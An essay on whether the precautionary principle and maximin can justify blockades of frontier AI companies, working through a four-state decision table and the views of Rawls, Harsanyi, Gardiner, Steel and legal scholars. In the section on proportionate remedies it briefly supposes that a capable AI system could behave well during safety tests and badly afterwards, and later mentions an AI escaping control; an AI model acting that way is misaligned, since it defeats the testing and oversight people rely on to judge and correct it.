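# The precautionary principle and maximin as standards for disruptive protest against AI development

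## Disruptive AI protest and the rules proposed to judge it

Disruptive protest is nonviolent protest that deliberately obstructs an activity, usually unlawfully, for example by blocking an office entrance. Campaigners have used it against racial segregation, oil pipelines and nuclear weapons. Some people now use it against the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because they believe these systems could cause a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police had arrested four people for blocking the lobby doors at the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. One of them, Guido Reichstadter of the group Stop AI, had earlier chained the doors of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*.

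Nobody can measure the probability of the catastrophe these protesters fear. Two rules seem suited to that kind of uncertainty, though it is unclear whether either can justify a blockade. The precautionary principle, from environmental law and policy, is roughly the idea that a serious threat can call for protective measures before science has confirmed it. Maximin, from decision theory, is the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is best.

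Philosophers have mostly discussed lawbreaking protest as civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* sets out the most widely accepted account, which defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. A blockade of an AI office usually fits this definition. It is indirect disobedience, because the protesters break trespass law, which they don't oppose, to object to AI development, which no law requires. Activists also call blockades direct action. *the case for civil disobedience for the ai movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes direct action as targeting the places, groups or property that cause the harm, for instance by sit-ins and blockades. Berglund (2023), in *Disruptive Protest, Civil Disobedience & Direct Action*, draws on both traditions to explain how disruptive movements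 claim legitimacy.

The alternative to a blockade is lawful protest, such as marches, petitions, lobbying and pickets. Aitchison (2018) points out in *Domination and Disobedience* that even the most peaceful march burdens others by making noise, closing roads and taking up police time. Aitchison distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons, from coercion, which interferes with their choices to make them do what they otherwise would not. The difference is partly a matter of degree. On Aitchison's view, blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, while blocking it for a week is coercive. Blocking a company's lobby for a day falls somewhere in between, and it puts little direct pressure on the company if its staff can work elsewhere. If such a blockade ever stopped AI development, it would almost certainly do so through the reactions of other people, such as voters, legislators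 or the company's own engineers.

Disruptive AI protest is also hard to justify because the harm it opposes is a forecast. People disputed the tactics of the sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters in the United States, but the segregation itself was an established fact. The disruption from a blockade at an AI company is certain but small, since staff cannot get in, police have to come and protesters go to court. The harm that the protesters hope to prevent is vast but uncertain, and it is also uncertain whether a blockade can help prevent it. The protesters are not alone in their fear. Pho noted that Anthropic itself warned, in the papers for its stock market listing, that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

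### Risk, deep uncertainty and decision rules

Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the relevant probabilities are available, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are unavailable or only partly available (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Risk*, 2007). Risk in this technical sense doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes could be, so even a penny bet on a fair coin is a decision under risk.

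Hardly any real choice is strictly a decision under risk, in which the probabilities are known, because even people who act on a definite estimate are rarely certain that it is right. Treating a choice as a decision under risk is therefore a simplification, though often a harmless one. Engineers who have watched a component fail over many years can treat its failure rate as known. For a new type of component they have only expert estimates, which they should expect to revise. Frontier AI is more like the new component, and in one respect it is harder to estimate the risk of, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

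Under deep uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot give well-founded probabilities for them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy research organisation RAND, uses the term more broadly to include cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how to value its outcomes. The dispute over AI has all of these features, but the missing probabilities matter most here because the rules differ in how they handle them. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, places AI among the cases that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers especially difficult for precaution. In these cases, an activity has significant benefits but could also lead to a catastrophe whose probability is difficult or impossible to specify.

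Calling the chance of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain describes the state of the evidence, and is compatible with people guessing at a number, as plenty do. A theorist who takes probabilities to be degrees of belief may object that any sincere and consistent number is a probability, and that nothing more is needed for it to be well-founded. But if two informed people put the chance at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent, and no available evidence would oblige either of them to move, neither estimate has much foundation. Some of the arguments for weighing a blockade by probabilities accept this and begin from the premise that a protester has to guess anyway.

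A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among the available acts based on their possible outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, decision theory takes the values of those outcomes as given and deals with how best to act on them. So two protesters might agree about every fact concerning AI and dread a catastrophe equally, but still act differently because they follow different rules.

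The rules also require different amounts of information. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. Expected-value weighing, the usual alternative to both precaution and maximin, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so it cannot be applied without estimates of both. The precautionary principle requires some evidence that a threat is real, and its defenders disagree about how much.

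### Halting AI and blocking a door

Arguments for disruptive AI protest often conflate whether society should halt frontier AI with whether a person may block a door to bring about that halt.

*Why aren’t we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience)*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how naturally this happens. It begins with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone. It then quotes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such dangers. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. If they would not, it asked governments to impose a moratorium, which halts a kind of development until stated conditions are met. The post goes on to list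 forms of direct action that could be used to pursue the pause, from pickets and slow marches to roadblocks and the occupation of AI offices. Even if Yudkowsky and the letter are both right, the step from the letter to the roadblocks needs a separate argument.

Protesters and governments have different options. A government with the power to enforce a moratorium on AI development can bring one about by ordering it. A protester who blocks a door directly achieves only the blockage, and any further effect depends on people the protester does not control. A rule that favours a moratorium over continued development therefore does not establish whether a blockade is better than a lawful march.

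Lawbreaking also has to meet conditions that a policy proposal does not. Rawls, whose account of civil disobedience is the best known, required a serious and long-standing injustice and allowed disobedience only as a last resort. Others add that it must have a good chance of success, since otherwise it exposes society to disorder for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on civil disobedience records doubts about both the last-resort and success conditions. A protester could keep writing petitions forever without reaching a last resort, and even a hopeless protest may win its beneficiaries some reprieve, as when people who hug trees delay the felling of a forest. The forest example does not apply easily to AI. The forest benefits from standing another day, but a blockade achieves very little if a catastrophe simply arrives a day later.

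Disruptive protest also raises the question of who should decide. Ronald Dworkin, writing about protests against nuclear weapons, thought disobedience unjustifiable when it rested on a judgement of policy rather than a fundamental principle of political morality. Robert Goodin answered that nobody can draw that line in a principled way. Opposition to frontier AI seems to be a judgement of policy, because it depends on forecasts and on a comparison of harms and benefits, but its supporters would say that a threat to everyone's life raises a question of principle if anything does. In either case, forcing the issue on a majority that has not agreed can be wrong even if society should halt frontier AI.

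Conversely, someone who is undecided about a halt might defend a blockade as a way to put a neglected danger on the public agenda, which is one of the benefits that democratic theorists claim for civil disobedience. Many people in the AI safety movement seem to hold the opposite position, favoring a halt but not blockades. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. This gap need not be hypocritical, since one can think a halt is urgent and also think that blockades will not produce it.

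### One day's blockade in four states of the world

A small example allows the rules to be compared on equal terms. A protester has one day and can either take part only in lawful protest or blockade the entrance of a frontier AI company. The protester does not know whether frontier AI is safe or dangerous, and if it is dangerous, its continued development ends in catastrophe. The protester also does not know whether the blockade would be decisive, meaning that it would stop development everywhere and for good. A blockade that closed one company while its competitors carried on would not be decisive.

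Together these possibilities give four states of the world. The unit of value is the total burden that one day's blockade places on staff, police and the protesters themselves, beyond what lawful protest would have placed on them. All the figures are stipulated, and nobody has measured them.

| State of the world | Lawful protest only | One day's blockade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous and decisive | −1,000,000 | −1 |
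| Dangerous, not decisive | −1,000,000 | −1,000,001 |
| Safe and decisive | 100 | −1 |
| Safe, not decisive | 100 | 99 |

Each entry is the value of the outcome, minus 1 if the blockade takes place. A catastrophe counts as −1,000,000 and safe AI that goes ahead as 100. Stopping development counts as 0 because it brings neither catastrophe nor benefit.

In the dangerous and decisive state, lawful protest does not stop the development and the catastrophe follows, valued at −1,000,000. "Decisive" means that a blockade would stop the development, whether or not anyone mounts one. If the protester mounts one, the only loss is the day's disruption, valued at −1.

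If AI is dangerous and the blockade is not decisive, the catastrophe happens whatever the protester does. The outcome is −1,000,000 with lawful protest and −1,000,001 with the blockade, because the blockade adds a day's disruption to the catastrophe.

If AI is safe and the blockade is decisive, lawful protest lets the benefits arrive, valued at 100. The blockade stops a development that would have done only good, leaving just the harm of the disruption, valued at −1. A blockade that averts catastrophe also scores −1, because it too leaves a world without the technology after one day's disruption. People in that world might never find out whether the blockade had prevented a catastrophe or stopped a beneficial technology.

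In the remaining state, AI is safe and the blockade does not stop it. Lawful protest ends at 100, and the blockade at 99.

The protester's choice does not affect which state is actual. Blocking a door does not make AI more dangerous, and strongly wanting the blockade to be decisive does not make it decisive.

Several of the example's assumptions favor the blockade. Lawful protest does not stop the development in any of the four states, though in reality it might. The blockade never backfires, for instance by turning the public or the company's engineers against the cause. And 100 is a modest value for the benefits of safe AI, which might include a cure for cancer, one of the hopes Ethics Unwrapped mentions. However, the blockade gets no credit for anything short of a complete stop, such as a delay or a new safety law. Changing these assumptions would change the result under some rules but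 not others.

Neither option is better in every state. Compared with lawful protest, the blockade gains 999,999 if AI is dangerous and the blockade is decisive. It loses 101 if AI is safe and the blockade is decisive, and 1 in each state where it is not decisive. The protester has to choose without knowing which state is actual, and the table alone is not enough to determine which option to choose.

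## Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The protester in the example could use the precautionary principle as a decision rule, but it is a family of rules, some far more demanding than others. Under the weak version, lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat is not a reason to postpone protective measures. The strong version applies wherever nobody can rule out a serious threat, and it requires either protective measures or a halt to the activity until someone shows that it is safe.

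Few people reject the weak version. Daniel Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that critics call it true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They call the strong version incoherent, because precautions carry risks of their own. A campaigner can easily win agreement to the weak version and then, perhaps without noticing, draw a conclusion that only the strong version supports.

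### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has the same three parts. A damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might cause. A knowledge condition specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm. When both hold, the principle calls for a remedy, which can range from research on alternatives to a complete ban. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) built on this analysis.

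Suppose a legislature requires AI developers to let outside experts test a system before release if credible evidence indicates that it could kill thousands of people. The legislature could strengthen this rule by changing any part of it. Lowering the damage condition from thousands of deaths to a single injury would extend the rule to many more systems. Relaxing the knowledge condition from credible evidence to bare possibility would extend it to nearly all of them, since hardly anyone can prove that a complex system will never hurt somebody. Replacing the tests with a ban would cover the same systems but burden developers much more.

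A version can also be strong in one part and weak in another. A ban that applied only after scientists had proved that a system would cause mass death would be drastic but would almost never come into force. The catastrophe principle, as Manson called it, is at the other extreme, because the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a remedy.

Turner and Hartzell add that "precautionary measure" is ambiguous. People can abstain from the activity, make the harm less likely, limit the harm if it occurs, or arrange in advance to repair it. For AI, these might mean halting development, improving safety testing, restricting what a system can connect to, and setting up a compensation fund. A compensation fund is a sensible precaution against faulty medical software but useless against human extinction.

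### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for states to postpone "cost-effective measures". The damage condition is fairly demanding, but the knowledge condition only rules out requiring full certainty, without setting another standard of evidence.

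Principle 15 doesn't specify a remedy either. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still conforms to it, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government that left AI companies alone because it wanted the tax revenue would not violate it.

The Wingspread Statement is stronger. It came out of a 1998 conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In the text published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which sponsored the conference, "precautionary measures should be taken" against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. The proponent of the activity bears the burden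 of proof, and the decision process must be open and democratic and must consider every alternative, including no action.

Even so, the statement does not specify which measures to take, so a modest research programme might satisfy it. Turner and Hartzell also complain that its passive voice leaves open who should take the measures and who should pay for them.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was written for officials who apply the principle, and it presents their task as balancing the freedom of individuals and industry against the need to reduce risk. In its announcement, the Commission said that measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with similar measures already in force. It also said that officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, and review the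 measures as new data arrive.

"Proportionate to the chosen level of protection" means that a society first decides how much risk it will accept and then chooses measures to match. The Commission called this judgement an entirely political responsibility and accepted that "the right answer may be not to act", as quoted in CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*. But the available remedies include stopping the distribution of products likely to be hazardous and withdrawing them from the market, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. The Commission's version permits very strong remedies but seldom requires them, so it is hard to place on a single scale from weak to strong.

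### Decision rule, procedure and evidence

These texts also differ in the kind of guidance they offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of precautionary principle: rules for which action to take, rules for the process of reaching a decision, and rules for how to treat evidence.

Principle 15 makes most sense as a constraint on procedure. It rules out only one argument, "we should wait for proof". Wingspread's requirements for openness and a full range of alternatives are also procedural.

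As a rule of evidence, precaution concerns which mistakes to avoid. A regulator can wrongly conclude that a safe product is dangerous or that a dangerous product is safe. Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false alarms, because false findings would distort later research. Many defenders of precaution think regulators should worry more about missed dangers. Toxicologists already take this approach when they divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans.

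Critics object that giving extra weight to alarming evidence will leave people with false beliefs. This objection applies to people who actually believe the worst, but much less to toxicologists who adopt a cautious working assumption and replace it when better data come in. An AI regulator could likewise treat a new system as dangerous until tests indicate otherwise, without believing that it is.

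Only a decision rule could direct a protester to block a door. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed one that rules out any act with some chance, however small, of an outcome below a fixed floor. Suppose the floor in the four-state example is −1,000 and no state is impossible. The rule excludes lawful protest, which has an outcome of −1,000,000 if AI is dangerous, and the blockade, which has an outcome of −1,000,001 if AI is dangerous and the blockade is not decisive. This leaves the protester with no options. The rule would be more useful to a government that could reliably enforce a halt, because that option would stay above the floor. Stephen Gardiner proposed another precautionary decision rule, which is a restricted form of maximin.

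### The plausibility threshold

If the mere possibility of disaster were enough to require precaution, almost any act would require it. Most philosophers who defend the principle therefore add a plausibility threshold, the minimum evidence a feared outcome needs before precaution applies. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, describe this requirement as widely accepted. They think it would be absurd, for example, to take precautions against a one-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from a food additive.

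Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, defends the threshold and reconciles it with the common idea that the worse the feared harm, the less evidence precaution needs. Taken alone, this idea would let people justify almost anything by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Hopster therefore applies the threshold first and allows the lower standard of evidence only for threats that pass it. In Hopster's view, fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks do not pass, however many people might be affected, because they have no credible scientific basis.

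This ordering is especially important for AI because the feared harm is about as large as a harm can be. Without a threshold, any story that ended in human extinction would justify a halt. A threshold requires those calling for a halt to give good grounds for taking the story seriously, though they don't have to show that it is likely.

Carter and Peterson doubt that anyone can set the threshold in a principled way, mainly because an estimate of a risk can itself be unreliable. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two figures gives one in a hundred billion, so doubt about the estimate would make the substance look safer, which is backwards. If each figure instead had its own cut-off, a tiny drop in confidence could turn a negligible risk into one that calls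 for precaution, even if the estimated risk had also become much smaller.

The multiplication goes wrong because it ignores the 99 per cent chance that the expert is mistaken. If the chance of cancer were one in a thousand in that case, the overall chance would also be about one in a thousand. But correcting the calculation requires an estimate of the risk if the expert is mistaken, and under deep uncertainty nobody has a well-founded one. Hopster argues that the puzzle can be solved for the precautionary principle, but for AI the threshold will probably remain a matter of judgement, though some cases will fall clearly above or below it.

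Carter and Peterson raise another puzzle about who decides how severe a harm is. An environmental regulator would see the extinction of a salmon species in Alaska as a grave loss, while a construction company would see it as a minor one, so they will disagree about how much evidence is needed to stop a building project. This is less of a problem for human extinction, which would be as bad for AI developers as for everyone else, but it still arises for smaller harms, such as job losses from automation.

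Whether an AI catastrophe meets the threshold is disputed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It also quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which dismissed such fears as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". The survey records opinions about systems that did not yet exist, so it is much weaker evidence than a toxicology study. But the threshold requires only good grounds for taking the threat seriously, and concern this widespread among people who know the technology is hard to equate with the 5G scare.

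The threshold also does not require most experts to agree. Druzin and colleagues note that, in a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

### Proportionate remedies

Even when a threat passes the threshold, Steel requires the remedy to be proportionate, meaning roughly that its aggressiveness should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He makes this more exact with two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

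Supporters of a moratorium on frontier AI might rely on a version of the principle that forbids any policy for which there is some scientific evidence of a possible catastrophe. The moratorium passes the consistency test only if this version does not forbid it too. If there were comparable evidence that a moratorium would cause a catastrophe by driving development into secret and less careful military programmes, this version would forbid the moratorium and so could not justify it. Supporters could respond by showing that this evidence was much weaker and adopting a stricter knowledge condition that only the threat from continued development met.

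Steel's efficiency test favors compulsory safety testing over a moratorium if both would protect people equally well, because testing costs less. Supporters of a moratorium therefore need to argue that testing would not protect people as well, perhaps because a sufficiently capable system could behave well during the tests and badly afterwards. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about whether testing would be enough, and invoking precaution does not settle it.

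Comparing the downsides of different precautions could go on indefinitely if every uncertainty had to be resolved first. Steel therefore rules out comparisons that make scientific uncertainty a reason to keep postponing action. Under this rule, a government that spent twenty years studying whether testing or a moratorium was better would not be acting proportionately.

### What the weak and strong versions imply for AI

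The weak version counters one argument, that uncertainty about a threat justifies delay. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whose view Druzin and colleagues discuss, holds that regulation aimed at existential threats from AI should wait until regulators know more. Under the weak version, if the threat is serious and plausible, regulators' limited knowledge is not a reason to wait. The same reply applies to an executive who tells a protester that nobody has proved AI to be dangerous.

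The weak version does not answer McGinnis's other argument, that AI will certainly bring substantial benefits and regulation would hold them back. Those lost benefits would count against regulation even under Principle 15, which mentions only cost-effective measures. Someone who accepts the weak version could respond to the threat by funding safety research, requiring companies to report accidents, licensing the largest systems or halting their development. The weak version makes lack of proof a bad reason for doing nothing, but it does not determine which of these responses to choose, so the conclusion that development should stop is a further claim.

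The strong version can support a moratorium, such as the one proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably and strong public support.

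In Manson's terms, the damage condition covers harms up to human extinction, the knowledge condition is that people have raised serious concerns, and the remedy is a ban. The statement's demand for public support goes beyond precaution, because it would keep the ban in place even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. The statement is also narrower than many protesters' demands because it opposes only superintelligence, and a company could argue that the frontier systems it is building today are not superintelligence.

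Under a ban of this kind, development stops by default, and those who want to resume it have to supply the evidence. Wingspread also calls for this reversal of the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues consider it logical for AI, since developers should fully understand the threat from their products before putting them on the market. They also cite Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who argued in a dissent about nuclear testing that the party causing a possible danger often holds most of the information about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that requiring a company to show safety gives it a reason to investigate, whereas it has a reason not to look for harm if it may proceed until others prove it.

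Reversing the burden of proof doesn't amount to a ban, as MacLeod argued in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*. The effect depends on how much proof the developer must provide and whether work may continue in the meantime. Critics sometimes assume that developers would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would end all innovation, but defenders usually have a lower standard in mind. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a high standard by requiring a broad consensus, which might take decades to form, if it ever does, because AI researchers disagree so sharply.

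The strong version tends towards halts for another reason. Turner and Hartzell observe that the less evidence the principle requires, the less anyone will know about which precautions would work. If nobody understands how an AI system might escape control, nobody can be confident that a given safety test would catch the problem. Halting development has the advantage of preventing the harm whatever its cause, but only if the halt is enforced everywhere.

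### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They first claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law, since many treaties on the environment and public health include it. They then turn to the right to life. Human rights law forbids states to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats to life, including those from private companies or nature.

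The crucial step concerns uncertain threats. In cases about policing, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. The risk of an AI catastrophe would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts and treaty bodies have since moved towards precaution. In 2019, for instance, the United Nations Human Rights Committee held that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no death results, and endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the same reasoning covers AI.

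Several steps in this argument can be challenged, and the article itself cites much of the authority against it. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively ruled that precaution was a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee's endorsement also concerned environmental harm, so a court could decline to extend it to AI by analogy.

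Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish a duty to halt AI. States would have to assess the danger and create a legal framework to protect life, but they would have considerable freedom in choosing the means, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave the form of regulation open. They also concede that reading the principle as reversing the burden of proof, which would most strongly support a moratorium, does not yet have sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt this reading in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

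### Who has to take the precautions

All these versions place duties on those who regulate a dangerous activity or carry it out. Principle 15 applies to states, and the Commission wrote its guidelines for public decision-makers. Druzin and colleagues also defend a legal duty for states, and they accept that private companies currently have no direct obligation under human rights law to take precautions against an AI catastrophe. Versions that shift the burden of proof place it on developers. Governments would have to enact and enforce a prohibition on superintelligence.

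Wingspread looks like an exception because the Science and Environmental Health Network text includes communities and "other individuals" among those who must adopt a precautionary approach to all human endeavors. The most natural reading is that individuals should be careful in what they themselves do, as a farmer might be with a new pesticide. The statement also gives people whom an activity may affect a part in the decision process, but not the power to stop the activity. When Turner and Hartzell rewrote the principle to make clear who must act, they assigned the duty to "whoever is doing or contributing to" the risky activity, which does not include a protester outside an AI company's office.

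The strong version's remedy, a halt to development, is likewise one that governments and companies can order but protesters cannot. A protester who appeals to precaution can accuse a government or company of neglecting its duty, but these versions do not address whether that neglect entitles a citizen to enforce the duty by blocking a door.

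## Maximin: choosing by the worst outcome

Gardiner's precautionary rule is based on maximin. To apply maximin, a decision-maker lists the available acts and the possible states of the world, finds the lowest value each act could have, and picks the act whose lowest value is highest. If w(c, s) is the value of act c in state s, maximin selects the act c with the largest min w(c, s), where the minimum is taken over all states s. The formula doesn't use probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied it in 1950. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes maximin as "intentionally ultra-conservative".

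Suppose a government could enforce a moratorium on frontier AI everywhere, at no cost. With the values from the four-state example, its choice looks like this:

| Policy | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 |
| Continued development | −1,000,000 | 100 |

The worst outcome of a moratorium is 0 and the worst outcome of continued development is −1,000,000, so maximin selects the moratorium. It would do so even if the benefits of safe AI were worth a billion instead of 100, and even if the danger were extremely unlikely.

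For the protester, however, maximin selects lawful protest over the blockade by one unit, because the worst outcome of lawful protest is −1,000,000 and the worst outcome of the blockade is −1,000,001. A moratorium removes the worst case, but a blockade that fails leaves it in place and adds a day's disruption. The 999,999 units that a decisive blockade would save don't affect the choice, because they don't change the worst outcome of either act. Someone who uses maximin to argue for halting AI may therefore have to reject a blockade meant to bring the halt about.

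One unit is a small difference on which to base such a choice. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous outside statistics, discussed a similar problem. Suppose one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays 1/n in the first case and 1 in the second. Maximin always selects the second option, since 1/n is more than 0. If n is a million, this means giving up the chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agreed that following the rule becomes irrational at some point as n grows, but he answered that such lopsided choices do not arise for the basic institutions of a society, which were his subject. The protester's choice, however, is just as lopsided, since lawful protest saves one unit in the worst case and forgoes 999,999 in another.

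### When Rawls thought the rule made sense

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the book that also contains his account of civil disobedience, Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. But he did not think maximin was a good guide to uncertain choices in general. He called it a rule of thumb that becomes plausible when a situation has three features:

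- The decision-maker has good reason to distrust estimates of the probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Rawls illustrated the rule with three bets. The first could lose $700 or win up to $1,200, the second could lose $800 or win up to $1,400, and the third would win between $500 and $800. Maximin selects the third. That choice makes sense for someone who needs $500 for rent, would be evicted after a loss, and has no idea how likely the losses are. It is much less compelling for a rich gambler who can afford to lose, or for anyone who knows that losses almost never happen.

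The choice in Rawls's thought experiment has all three features to a high degree, because the people making it know almost nothing about their prospects and are choosing for their whole lives. Rawls also thought it mattered that they must justify the choice to others, particularly their descendants, who could reasonably object to a gamble based on unreliable probabilities.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) later stressed that the rule for uncertain choices and the principle of favoring the worst-off members of society are "two very different things". He offered reasons for the principle of justice that did not depend on the decision rule. One can therefore reject his theory of justice and still accept maximin in the circumstances he described, or the other way round.

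### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The best-known objection to maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane could crash, so the worst outcome of going is death, which is worse than being stuck in a poor job. A follower of maximin must therefore stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job.

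Harsanyi thought maximin plainly irrational because it makes a person's behavior depend wholly on a possible misfortune, however unlikely. He argued that anyone who followed it could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

The example is a good reason to reject maximin as a rule for every choice, but it does not meet Rawls's conditions for using it. The traveler can look up how often planes crash, and so has little reason to distrust the probabilities. The traveler also cares a great deal about having a better job than the guaranteed one.

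Another of Harsanyi's arguments does apply to the restricted rule. He claimed that maximin gives reasonable advice only where it roughly agrees with maximizing expected utility, a version of expected-value weighing. If so, the restricted rule adds nothing. This argument depends on whether a person facing deep uncertainty has probabilities good enough to make the comparison. Harsanyi, as a Bayesian, held that a rational person can always act on subjective probabilities. But someone who thinks a guess about the probability of AI catastrophe deserves little weight will not see disagreement with a calculation based on that guess as a flaw in maximin.

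Rawls's published reply concerned Harsanyi's moral examples more than the flight. In one example, a doctor has a single dose of antibiotic for two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Favoring the worse-off patient would mean giving the drug to the one with cancer, whom it would help less. Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society, not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this defense inept because a health service has to make the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients. He also asked what number of people could mark the boundary between large and small.

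Harsanyi seems right that a decision's size alone cannot change which principle is correct. Even if Rawls's distinction between macro and micro decisions held, it would not help the protester, because one person's plans for a single day would not count as a macro decision, though a law governing AI development might.

### Gardiner's core and Thalos's objection

In 2006 Gardiner turned Rawls's three conditions into what he called a core precautionary principle. Under this principle, people should follow maximin when all three conditions hold and the threats under consideration are realistic. If any of these requirements isn't met, the principle does not apply, and people have to decide in some other way.

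Gardiner's requirement of realism acts as a plausibility threshold, which maximin needs more than most rules do. Maximin ignores probabilities, so a far-fetched disaster can decide the whole choice once it is included in the decision table, whereas a rule that multiplies by probabilities can give it very little weight.

Gardiner claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases of precaution, including the standard environmental ones. Thalos (2009) disputes this in *There is no core to precaution*, drawing on navigation to argue that precaution consists of many separate practices suited to different stages of dealing with a problem, from confronting it to resolving it. A ship's crew might post a lookout, slow down in fog and carry lifeboats. On this view, no single formula yields all of these practices, and ranking them as weak or strong makes little sense.

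This is a good objection to calling maximin the core of precaution. Most precautions that governments might take with AI, such as testing systems before release or keeping the ability to shut them down, are more like posting the lookout and carrying the lifeboats than like choosing between two policies by their worst cases. But maximin may still be right in the narrower circumstances where Gardiner's conditions hold.

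### Are the benefits of AI too large for maximin?

Two of Rawls's conditions are fairly easy to defend for a government considering a moratorium. The probabilities are untrustworthy, and continued development could lead to an outcome that hardly anyone could accept. The condition about gains is much more doubtful, because it requires the government to care little about gains beyond what a moratorium guarantees.

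People differ in how good that world seems to them. A healthy and prosperous person might be content with existing technology. For someone with a disease that only future AI could cure, continued development offers far more than a modest bonus.

A defender of the moratorium could reply that the gains need only be small compared with the possible loss, as 100 is small compared with 1,000,000. But many people would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe in exchange for a cure for cancer. They care about the gain and refuse the gamble only when the risk seems too high. If their choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is, they are not following maximin, which ignores probability.

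A better reply is that a moratorium could delay the benefits by some years instead of abolishing them, since it would end once developers met its conditions. Some patients would still die waiting, but society as a whole could more plausibly accept the delay as a tolerable minimum.

In *Maximin* (2020), Cass Sunstein takes a similarly mixed view of the rule for regulation in general. He thinks it is usually a bad guide because following it would tend to reduce well-being, but that it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. He also describes the chance of a technological miracle as the mirror image of a worst case, and frontier AI may carry both possibilities.

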